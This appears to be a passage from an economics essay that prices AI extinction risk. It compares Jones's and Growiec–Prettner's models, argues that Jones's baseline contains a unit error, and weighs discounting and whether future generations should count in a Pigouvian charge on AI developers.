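The table shows the solutions to both equations for an average American with 40 years left to live. The assumptions come from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose model of AI risk comes next. The American consumes about $56,000 a year and has a VSL of $10 million, so each year of life is worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption. An extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much, which economists call a risk aversion of 2. The person spreads the payment or compensation evenly over the 40 years, without discounting.

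| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (one basis point) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 | $106,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $408,000 | $690,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $690,000 | $2.2 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $896,000 | $8.6 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $1.05 million | No sum is enough |

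At a 1 percent risk, simple multiplication is only about 5 percent off in either direction. It breaks down at risks between 5 and 10 percent, and above about 18 percent no amount of money would persuade this person to bear the risk, because money improves life only for those who survive to spend it. Since multiplication is nearly accurate at 1 percent, the $830 trillion bill is unpayable mainly because it applies an American value of life to people with a fraction of an American income, and because it falls due at once, when most people could pay such a sum only over decades.

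As in Coase's argument about smoke, the correct measure for the charge depends on who holds the right. If the people at risk have a right not to be endangered, the charge should use willingness to accept, because using willingness to pay would mean asking them to buy their safety from the developer. If developers were entitled to impose the risk, willingness to pay would be correct, but few people would grant a company that entitlement over 8.3 billion others.

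The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept hardly matters for the amount of risk that a single AI model might plausibly add. At one basis point, the two differ by about a dollar. The wage studies behind most VSL estimates already measure willingness to accept. When the added risk is large, the charge should rise faster than the risk, and past some point no charge is high enough, so a regulator could only forbid the activity.

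### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much a society should spend to make it safer. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large.

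In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending on safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, humanity either goes extinct or survives, and safety spending lowers the chance of extinction. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

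**safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more on reducing it, and Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum. He sets the risk at 1 percent. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones takes as a case for spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

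A full solution also requires a rule for how the risk responds to money. Jones assumes that part of the risk is fixed and that spending wears away the rest:

**risk = fixed part + removable part × e^(−a × spending)**

The constant a measures how well spending works. In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that. A 40-year-old would have 30 years left when the danger arrives, so the value of life falls to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting at 1 percent a year. The table shows the results when Jones changes one input at a time.

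| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

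Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with initial risks from 0 to 2 percent and lives valued at $5 million to $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, even though he gave no weight to future generations. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

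### A mismatch of units

The baseline result can't be right as it stands. Jones's August 2025 slides give the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000 to each American, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Yet the recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, a total of 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 per person. Jones puts the value of eliminating the entire removable part of the risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

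The cause is a mismatch of units, because income in the model covers the whole ten-year period while the value of life is in single years of consumption. This makes the value of life ten times too large relative to income. The 1.8 percent figure has the same problem, since it is a share of one year's GDP, or 0.18 percent a year if people spread it over the decade.

Because the formula multiplies the risk by the value of life, making the value of life ten times too large has the same effect as making the risk ten times too large. For a danger ten years away, 15.8 percent of GDP is therefore the right answer for a risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. The right answer is 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk and 23.2 percent for a 20 percent risk. The median answers in Katja Grace and colleagues' survey were 5 and 10 percent, so anyone who accepts them can keep Jones's conclusion that society should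 spend enormous sums.

At Jones's own risk figure of 1 percent, the best spending is zero, because the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety and later dollars buy less. The best spending in every row of the table above also falls to zero, and a rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that zero would be best in more than four-fifths of them instead of a third. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk passes about 2.4 percent. The best amount then rises quickly, reaching 1 percent of GDP a year at a risk of about 2.6 percent.

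Jones's general account of when to spend nothing still holds after the correction, which only moves the line between spending nothing and spending something. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the risk is small, little of it can be removed, or money does little to remove it. Others have already repeated the 8 percent average, including Andrew Leigh in his lecture, and Jones still concludes in the published abstract that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios.

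### The charge does not depend on how well safety spending works

Jones's model helps show why a safety budget and a Pigouvian charge can move in different directions. In the next table, the risk is 10 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger is ten years away. The rows differ only in how much of the removable half would be eliminated by spending a year's GDP on safety. The last column is the charge on a developer that adds one more basis point of risk, at the reference valuation.

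| Removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains | Charge per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10% | $8.3 trillion |
| 20% | 7.2% | 9.3% | $8.3 trillion |
| 50% | 15.8% | 6.7% | $8.3 trillion |
| 80% | 12.5% | 5.7% | $8.3 trillion |

The charge doesn't depend on how well safety research works, because an added basis point of risk does the same harm whether or not anyone knows how to remove it. The best research budget rises and then falls as the research becomes more effective. When the research barely works, it isn't worth funding, and when it works very well, a smaller budget removes most of the risk.

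If a regulator set the charge equal to the best safety budget, the developer in the top row would pay nothing. Yet the reason not to build is strongest in that case, because nobody can make the technology much safer. The full charge gives the developer that reason. Jones's model can't lead to a decision not to build because it takes the building of AI as given. He covers whether to build in an earlier paper that weighs faster growth against extinction.

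Spending on protection should usually be well below the expected loss. In a 2002 paper on computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed that under broad assumptions the best investment never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss it protects against. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to the control of AI agents. In the 50 percent row, spending is about 26 percent of the removable loss. In Jones's published baseline, spending is 1.58 years of GDP to protect against a loss of 0.6 years, or more than 260 percent.

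### The share of consumption a planner would give up

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner avoid the question of effectiveness. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and could remove the risk completely by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year forever. They find the share that would make the planner indifferent between giving it up in a world with safe AI and fast growth, and keeping it in a world with the same growth and some risk of extinction.

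Their main results assume a risk aversion of 1, so that doubling consumption adds the same amount to welfare at any income. For a risk p that arrives immediately, their calculation reduces to:

**share given up = 1 − e^(−p × L)**

L measures how much the planner values survival. Their results imply that it equals 10.8 plus the growth rate divided by the discount rate. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, L is 20.8. Avoiding a risk of one basis point is then worth 0.2 percent of consumption, whether we use the formula or just multiply L by the risk. For a 10 percent risk, the formula gives 87 percent, while multiplication gives an impossible 208 percent.

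At all the growth and discount rates tested, the planner would give up about 70 percent of consumption or more to remove an immediate 10 percent risk. The next table shows how this share changes with the discount rate, again at 30 percent growth.

| Discount rate | Immediate 10% risk | 1% risk now and 1% in 50 years | Certain extinction in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Nearly 100% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
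| 1% | 98% | 52% | Nearly 100% |
| 3% | 87% | 25% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 18% | 27% |

Impatience has little effect on what the planner would give up to avoid an immediate risk, because even an impatient planner would lose everything at once, but it matters much more when the risk is distant. To avoid certain extinction in a century, the planner would give up 92 percent of consumption at a 3 percent discount rate and 27 percent at a 5 percent rate.

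These shares are less extreme than they sound because consumption in the model grows so fast. A society that gave up 87 percent of its consumption while growing at 30 percent a year would be back at today's level in about seven years. Almost nobody today would agree to seven years of such sacrifice, though, and the calculation assumes the growth is certain to follow.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate a form of willingness to accept, with faster growth as the compensation. With a risk aversion of 1, a discount rate of 3 percent and 30 percent growth, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the limit drops to 0.28 percent, and no growth rate they try raises it above about 0.3 percent. They conclude that society should probably not build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

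The lower limit depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which puts subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times the consumption in it, compared with 4.5 times in Jones's figures, and the average American's VSL would be nearly $1 billion. At a risk aversion of 1, the multiple is 10.8 and the VSL about $24 million, which is high but not absurd. The results they offer as a cautious lower bound are therefore the more believable ones. A charge calculated from their preferred case would be about 100 times the reference valuation for the same increment.

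Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in a companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, that extinction risk makes people more impatient. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but nobody can hedge against the death of everyone. In a population of constant size, the yearly chance of extinction therefore acts as a discount rate. If people came to believe in an unavoidable extra risk of 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate would become about 4 percent, and the share they would give up to avoid extinction in 100 years would fall from 92 to 59 percent.

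Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it, which is true of small reductions in risk. Lowering the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent adds about 11 years to humanity's expected survival, whereas lowering it from 10 percent to 9.9 percent adds about a tenth of a year. But removing the whole 10 percent risk is worth more than removing the whole 1 percent risk, so their result is a reason to prefer large reductions to small ones. It also means that a developer who adds to the risk in an already very dangerous world does somewhat less harm than the reference valuation implies.

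### Objections to Jones's model

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper when Jones presented it at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025. In his slides, Lashkari (2025), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he praises Jones for taking on the question with so little data but raises doubts about almost every part of the calculation.

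Lashkari thinks COVID-19 is a weak parallel, because the deaths were individual and observable and the costs of prevention were clear. He suggests climate change instead. Its trends are more predictable than those of AI, yet the United States spends only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it. Governments may well spend too little on the climate too, so the comparison helps predict what they will do about AI but is little help in deciding what they should do.

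He also asks whether spending on safety is really separate from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would slow development or change its direction, and AI investment was only about 1 percent of American GDP at the time. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right that safety requires slowing AI, it would mostly mean giving up growth, which Jones's division of income into consumption and safety spending leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines this trade-off by dividing a lab's computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes the models more capable.

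Lashkari's doubts about the probabilities matter more for Jones's budget than for a charge per basis point. He notes that forecasters tend to be overconfident and are influenced by how questions are worded, and that critics see the survey of AI researchers as the work of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that work like Jones's assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't consider what it would gain by doing so. Lashkari also asks whether society should be averse to ambiguity, which in his formula means choosing the action that does best under the worst plausible probability. A planner who followed that rule and found both groups' estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study plausible would plan for the concerned group's 20 percent and ignore the sceptics' 0.12 percent.

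In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) questions whether people value avoiding extinction as the sum of individual deaths avoided. She estimates that the United States halved an annual risk of 2.4 in a million by spending about $3 billion on asteroid deflection, which avoids about 4,100 expected American deaths over ten years. This implies a value of around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. Applied to everyone alive, it would lower the charge for a one-in-a-million increase in extinction risk from $83 billion to about $6 billion.

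This is weak evidence for a lower charge. A buyer who gets something cheaply may value it at far more than the price, so Chevalier has to assume that the government could have bought more protection at the same rate and chose not to. She also suggests that spending may be low because the public misjudges very small probabilities or because countries free-ride on one another. Either would lead governments to spend less than survival is worth to their citizens, which would make past spending a poor measure of the harm. The temptation to free-ride is probably stronger for AI, because slowing down also costs a country money.

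Jones does not seem to have replied to these objections directly, but he has stressed a smaller number in recent talks. In a January 2026 interview, Gilson (2026) still reports that Jones's modelling supports spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the simple calculation of $100,000 per person incomplete because it ignores how well the spending works. He says that a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion, is easy to justify, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for it.

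The $100 billion can be checked without the model. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing one basis point of extinction risk for 340 million Americans is worth $340 billion, so the spending pays for itself if it removes about 0.3 of a basis point. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove only about 0.12. But his curve doesn't treat the first dollars as especially effective, and little has been spent so far. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a *New York Times* column, cites an estimate that worldwide spending on AI's existential risk was a little over $100 million in 2024. The first few billion dollars could easily remove three times as much risk per dollar as Jones assumes, though nobody has measured how much any safety spending lowers the risk.

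## Asteroid defence: how future generations and discounting change the price

Jones's safety budgets and the reference valuation count only people alive now. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Jason Matheny counted everyone who might live over the next 1.6 million years. He estimated that defending the Earth against an extinction-level asteroid would cost $2.50 per year of life saved. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year raises that cost to $380,000.

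Nobody owes a charge for an asteroid strike because nobody causes it. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is equally harmful whether it comes from an asteroid or an AI system, so Matheny's method also gives a price for the risk an AI developer adds. Asteroids are a useful case because astronomers can estimate the probability of a strike from past impacts and counts of nearby objects, which leaves the value of the future as the main point of dispute.

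### Matheny's calculation

Matheny supposed that the world's population would hold steady at 10 billion. *Homo erectus*, a close relative of modern humans, lasted about 1.8 million years, and modern humans have existed for about 0.2 million, so he gave humanity another 1.6 million. That makes 16 quadrillion future years of life. He put the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, and supposed that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would halve it:

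**0.5 × 1 in a million × 16 quadrillion life-years = 8 billion life-years**

Dividing $20 billion by 8 billion life-years gives $2.50 per life-year, far below the $100,000 threshold that Shulman and Thornley tried. Even if humanity were certain to die out in 1,000 years, the cost would be $4,000 per life-year.

Matheny's $2.50 figure does not include discounting. The table adds discounting to his inputs, assuming the government spends the money now and the impact is equally likely in any year of the century.

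| Discount rate | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion | $2.50 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 million | $4,200 |
| 1% | 315,000 | $63,000 |
| 3% | 53,000 | $380,000 |
| 7% | 10,000 | $2 million |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1.6 million years count for as much as 33 undiscounted ones. Asteroid defence then costs more than $100,000 per life-year saved, and also more than $250,000, the reference value of a year of life.

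The charge on AI extinction risk changes just as much. Without discounting, one basis point of risk means an expected loss of 1.6 trillion life-years on Matheny's figures. At $250,000 each, that is $400 quadrillion, about 48,000 times the reference figure of $8.3 trillion. At a 3 percent discount rate, the same inputs give $8.3 trillion. This matches the reference figure by coincidence, because 10 billion people for 33 years is nearly the same number of life-years as 8.3 billion people for 40.

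RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports that Matheny also thought traditional life valuations would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. That looks too high for extinction alone, because his probability works out at one in 100 million a year, and the reference valuation would justify only $830 million a year at that risk. The larger figure probably includes smaller impacts that would kill many people but not everyone. The article also relays a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh that values all present and future lives at $150 quintillion and would justify spending $750 trillion a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a yearly risk of 5 in a million, 500 times Matheny's. At Matheny's risk, Walsh's valuation would justify $1.5 trillion a year,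 which is still far more than any government would spend.

In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) replaced the hypothetical defence system with real telescope surveys, which cost about $600 million. He put the chance of an impact by an object at least 10 kilometres wide at 1 in 1.5 million a century, and assumed that such an impact would have at least a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. This gives an extinction risk of 1 in 150 million a century, 150 times lower than Matheny's. With 100 trillion future lives at stake and a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would avert the disaster, the surveys cost $18,000 per life saved.

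Newberry's other estimate excludes extinction. Objects between 1 and 10 kilometres wide had a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a century and might kill 1.9 billion people, which gives a cost of $31,600 per life. Counting 100 trillion future people therefore improves cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of two, because the smaller impacts are much more likely. Newberry puts the cost of finding the remaining asteroids at about $75,000 per life, but this assumes that detection would prevent every death. Keeping his 1 in 20 chance of prevention raises the cost to $1.5 million per life, which is still well below the VSL.

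Some projects of this kind can still be worth funding after discounting. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applied a similar method to a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases by 1 percent of its level. It estimated a cost per life-year of between 12.5 cents and $1,600, depending on the model of the risk. Replacing its 10 quadrillion future life-years with those of 10 billion people, discounted at 3 percent a year, makes every figure 30,000 times higher. The lowest becomes $3,750, which is still very cheap, and the highest becomes $48 million. At that discount rate, whether the programme is worth funding depends mostly on the probability of extinction.

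### The value of a lasting population

A short formula covers all these cases. Suppose the population stays the same size, each year of life has a fixed value, r is the discount rate, and h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. A year of humanity's life t years from now counts for 1/(1 + r)^t because of discounting, and it happens only if humanity has survived that long, which has probability (1 − h)^t. Adding up all the years gives a geometric series whose sum is very nearly 1 ÷ (r + h):

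**value of a lasting population = people × value of a life-year ÷ (r + h)**

For 8.3 billion people at $250,000 a year, the top of the fraction is $2.08 quadrillion.

| r + h | Value of a lasting population | Share from the next 40 years | Charge for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $30 quadrillion | 93% | $30 billion |
| 3% | $69 quadrillion | 69% | $69 billion |
| 1% | $208 quadrillion | 33% | $208 billion |
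| 0.1% | $2.1 quintillion | 4% | $2.1 trillion |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the formula values the whole future of humanity at $69 quadrillion, less than the $83 quadrillion the reference valuation assigns to the people alive today. The formula's figure is lower because it discounts everyone's years, including those of people now alive, while the reference valuation counts 40 undiscounted years for each person. Of the $69 quadrillion, about $48 quadrillion is for people now alive and $21 quadrillion is for people born later.

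The $10 million VSL may already reflect people's impatience. Economists often derive a value per life-year by dividing the VSL by discounted life expectancy, as *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* explains. Discounting at 3 percent reduces 40 years to 23, so a life-year is worth $433,000 and the lasting population $120 quadrillion. The future then adds 44 percent to the reference valuation. With a 7 percent discount rate, it adds only 7 percent. Either way, at official American rates, a regulator would set a similar charge whether or not it included future generations.

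If the value per life-year also grows by g percent a year, the denominator becomes r + h − g. With h left out, HHS's forecast growth rate of 1.117 percent raises the total from $69 quadrillion to $110 quadrillion at a 3 percent discount rate, and from $104 quadrillion to $235 quadrillion at 2 percent. At 1 percent, only slightly below the forecast growth rate, each later year is worth more than the one before, so the sum and the charge are infinite.

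### Extinction risk as a discount rate

If r is zero, the value of the future depends only on the chance of extinction from other causes. The estimates Shulman and Thornley use for AI, pandemics and nuclear war come to 17 percent a century, or about 0.19 percent a year. If that risk lasted forever, humanity could expect to survive about 540 more years, and the future would be worth $1.1 quintillion, 13 times the reference valuation. If the risk lasted one century and then fell to one in a million a year, the future would be worth about 1,500 times as much as under constant risk, or $1.7 sextillion (a sextillion is a thousand quintillion). Someone who expects great danger can therefore put an enormous price on extinction only if they also expect the danger to pass.

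Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, assumed a constant yearly risk from everything except natural causes and asked how much halving it for a century would be worth. They used experts' statements, which imply a risk of about 7 to 77 percent a century. Across that range, halving the risk adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival, or 296 to 412 billion life-years.

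Such different risks give similar answers because the yearly risk, h, nearly cancels out of the formula when it is low. Halving h for 100 years lowers the chance of extinction by about 50 × h, and the future this protects lasts 1/h years on average, so the expected gain is about 50 years whatever h is. But the charge for a fixed increment of risk varies greatly over the same range. A lasting population is worth $141 quadrillion at the highest risk and $2.8 quintillion at the lowest, so the charge for a one-in-a-million increment ranges from $141 billion to $2.8 trillion.

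Their dollar figures are less dependable. They put the benefit at $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one passage and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in another, and their life-years multiplied by their figure for income per person would give a third range, $3,900 to $5,400 trillion. The model also fails at ordinary rates. Income growth above 0.01 percent a year makes the benefits infinite, as expected from the r + h − g formula. Discount rates above 0.0001 percent can make them negative, which makes no sense for a reduction in extinction risk and probably happens because the model forces extinction to occur within 1.6 million years. Under the formula, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.19 percent, halving the risk for a century is worth 48 years of humanity's life undiscounted, 4.8 years at a 1 percent discount rate and 0.9 years at 3 percent.

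In their companion paper on impatience, Growiec and Prettner find that the chance of extinction enters the discount rate in full for a selfish person, a family, a gene, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. These four perspectives differ only in how they treat ordinary deaths. A selfish person discounts for them fully, while a gene discounts for them partly even when births keep pace with deaths, because each child carries only half of a parent's genome.

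They allow one exception to their conclusion that a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it. If people trust a particular measure to work, they lower their estimate of the risk when they approve it, and the extra impatience caused by the threat disappears.

One lab's recklessness could lower the charge on its competitors. Suppose the discount rate is zero and a reckless lab raises the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1 to 1 percent. The charge on another lab for adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction then falls by 90 percent, from $2.1 trillion to $208 billion. At a 3 percent discount rate, it falls only from $67 billion to $52 billion. A regulator could avoid this problem by calculating every charge at the risk that would remain if all the labs behaved well.

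### Reasons to discount, and whether they apply to lives

Economists usually build a discount rate from two parts:

**discount rate = impatience + risk aversion × growth in consumption**

The second part of the discount rate exists because descendants will probably be richer and so get less from an extra dollar. With a risk aversion of 2 and consumption growth of 1.5 percent a year, this part alone is 3 percent.

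Discounting because future people will be richer makes sense for dollars but not for lives. A year of life is presumably worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If an extra dollar is worth 3 percent less each year, the dollar value of a life-year must rise by at least 3 percent a year to keep its worth constant, which cancels the discount. A regulator who discounts at 3 percent while holding the VSL fixed is assuming that richer people's lives are worth less.

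Impatience is the preference for having something sooner. In experiments, people discount the future by about 33 percent a year on average, according to a study that Growiec and Prettner cite, while macroeconomists use about 5 percent in their models. Someone who prefers a holiday this year to a longer one next year harms no one else, but a developer can't use that defence for discounting the deaths of other people's grandchildren.

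The discount for the chance of dying out does apply to lives, because people whom one extinction has already prevented from existing lose nothing from a later one. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1 percent a year for this reason, which gives the bottom row of the table above. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) defend discounting for extinction risk by imagining that people choose a policy without knowing which generation they will belong to. Their method gives a definite answer only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare has upper and lower limits.

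Discounting lives for any other reason leads to strange conclusions. At 3 percent, one death today counts for as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. *Should Severity Assessments in Healthcare Priority Setting be Risk- and Time-Sensitive?* compares a woman whose illness will kill her in a month with a woman 20 years younger whose genetic condition will kill her at the same age. Both lose the same amount of life, and it is hard to find a rational reason to call the later death less bad.

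The best argument for discounting lives as well as money is that doing otherwise can justify endless delay. In 1983 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out that if a planner discounts money but not lives, postponing a life-saving programme always looks better than starting it. A fund of $20 billion that earns 3 percent a year grows to $384 billion in a century and could then save 19 times as many people, and the same would be true again a century later. This is a difficulty for a hospital budget, but it matters less for extinction, because a society that postpones its defences may not survive to spend the fund.

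### Who counts

Whether a charge should include future people at all is a separate question. The person-affecting view leaves out people whose existence depends on what we do. Beckstead, Singer and Wage trace this exclusion to the claim that bringing people into existence cannot benefit them, however good their lives.

Ordinary ideas about having children support the person-affecting view. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers the happy third child she could have had but didn't, and argues against antinatalists that having the child would not have been wrong. A defender of the view adds that not having the child was not wrong either, because nobody missed out on a life. By the same reasoning, a developer who prevented future lives would not owe anyone compensation for them. This fits a Pigouvian charge very well, since the charge is for harm to outsiders,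 and people who never exist cannot be outsiders.

On the person-affecting view, the charge is about the same as the reference valuation. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, assumed 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life-years in total. At $250,000 per life-year, the loss is $62 quadrillion, or $62 billion for a one-in-a-million increment of risk.

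If the charge counts only people now alive, it depends on when the extinction would happen. Suppose ages were spread evenly up to 80 and everyone died at 80. In 40 years' time, half of the people now alive would have died already and the rest would have half as long left on average, so extinction would cause only a quarter of the loss of life. The charge for a one-in-a-million risk would fall from $83 billion to $21 billion, and for an extinction 100 years away it would be zero. Few people would accept that. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* notes that someone who plants a bomb with a 1,000-year timer still harms the people it kills, so some versions of the view count everyone who would be alive at the time. But the release of a major technology changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century almost everyone alive would be someone who would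 not have existed without it. Stricter versions, which count only people who would exist either way, would leave almost all of them out, and these versions have trouble explaining why planting the bomb is wrong.

The total view avoids this problem by counting every good life equally, whenever it is lived. Its best-known argument is the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone, which Alexandrie and Eden set out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* If only the present generation counts, the step from peace to 99 percent is far worse than the step from 99 to 100 percent. At the reference valuation, the last step kills 83 million more people and costs $830 trillion, about 1 percent of the cost of killing everyone. Parfit thought the last step was much worse, because survivors of the 99 percent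 war could rebuild. Anyone who agrees has to give some weight to people who do not yet exist.

Counting all of Matheny's future life-years at $250,000 gives a loss of $4 sextillion, and a one-in-a-million increment costs $4 quadrillion.

One objection is that the total view raises the price of ordinary deaths too. Alexandrie and Eden observe that bed nets change how many people will live in the future. If nothing limits population growth, killing 1 percent of people today leaves every later generation 1 percent smaller, so the expected loss of future lives is the same as from a 1 percent chance of extinction. A regulator who charged AI developers for lost future lives would then have to charge the soot factory for them as well. If instead the planet has a fixed carrying capacity, the population recovers from ordinary deaths and only extinction has a permanent effect.

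The possibility that the future will be bad also lowers the charge. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a longer future makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions the treatment of animals as a bad sign. If there were a 20 percent chance that future lives would be as bad as good lives are good, the expected value of the future would fall by 40 percent. At a 50 percent chance it would be zero, and the charge would cover only the people alive now.

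Several positions lie between the two views. Critical-level utilitarianism counts a new life as an improvement only to the extent that it is better than a threshold. If a typical life is twice as good as the threshold, each future life counts for half its full value. Another position gives later lives steadily less weight. Beard and Kaczmarek defend it in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, partly because we have special duties to people close to us and because future people may never exist. Their strongest argument is that most people think it right to care more about their children than about strangers in the year 5000. But a duty to one's own children doesn't reduce what one owes to strangers for endangering them, which is what the charge measures. Beckstead (2013) argues against both person-affecting views and views on which extra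 lives have diminishing value.

A third possibility is to count a limited number of future people. In one case, Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present one and values each newborn life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value at stake. The best spending on AI safety rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. In his simulations, the average rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33 to 15 percent. Exactly tripling the value at stake would give about 27 percent rather than 29.5, so he seems to have discounted present lives for the ten-year wait but not future ones.

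Both figures contain the unit mismatch explained in the previous section. Once that is corrected, the optimal spending at a 1 percent risk is zero if only living people count, but between about 3 and 5 percent of GDP a year if one future generation also counts.

The table gives the charge on each view, with OpenAI's break-even risk at $50 billion of revenue.

| Who counts | Loss from extinction | Charge for one in a million | OpenAI's break-even risk |
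|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, extinction in 40 years | $21 quadrillion | $21 billion | 1 in 420,000 |
| People now alive, extinction today | $83 quadrillion | $83 billion | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Everyone, weight falling 1% a year | $208 quadrillion | $208 billion | 1 in 4.2 million |
| People now alive and one future generation | $249 quadrillion | $249 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Everyone, 0.1% yearly risk, future lives count half | $1.1 quintillion | $1.1 trillion | 1 in 22 million |
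| Everyone, 0.1% yearly risk | $2.1 quintillion | $2.1 trillion | 1 in 42 million |
| Everyone for 1.6 million years | $4 sextillion | $4 quadrillion | 1 in 80 billion |

### The dismal theorem

The value of the future can also become infinite without any future people. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in about two centuries, when a catastrophe might have left them with very little. Setting today's consumption at 1, the answer is:

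**price today = β × average of C^(−η)**

Here C is uncertain future consumption, η is risk aversion, and β is a discount factor for impatience. With a risk aversion of 2, each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit of it 100 times more valuable. The average value of an extra unit stays finite only if each such fall eventually becomes more than 100 times less likely than the one before.

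The average is finite if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than it looks. Allowing for this gives a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the probability of outcomes falls so slowly as they become more extreme that the average is infinite, however small β is. This result, the dismal theorem, holds for any positive risk aversion and any finite amount of evidence.

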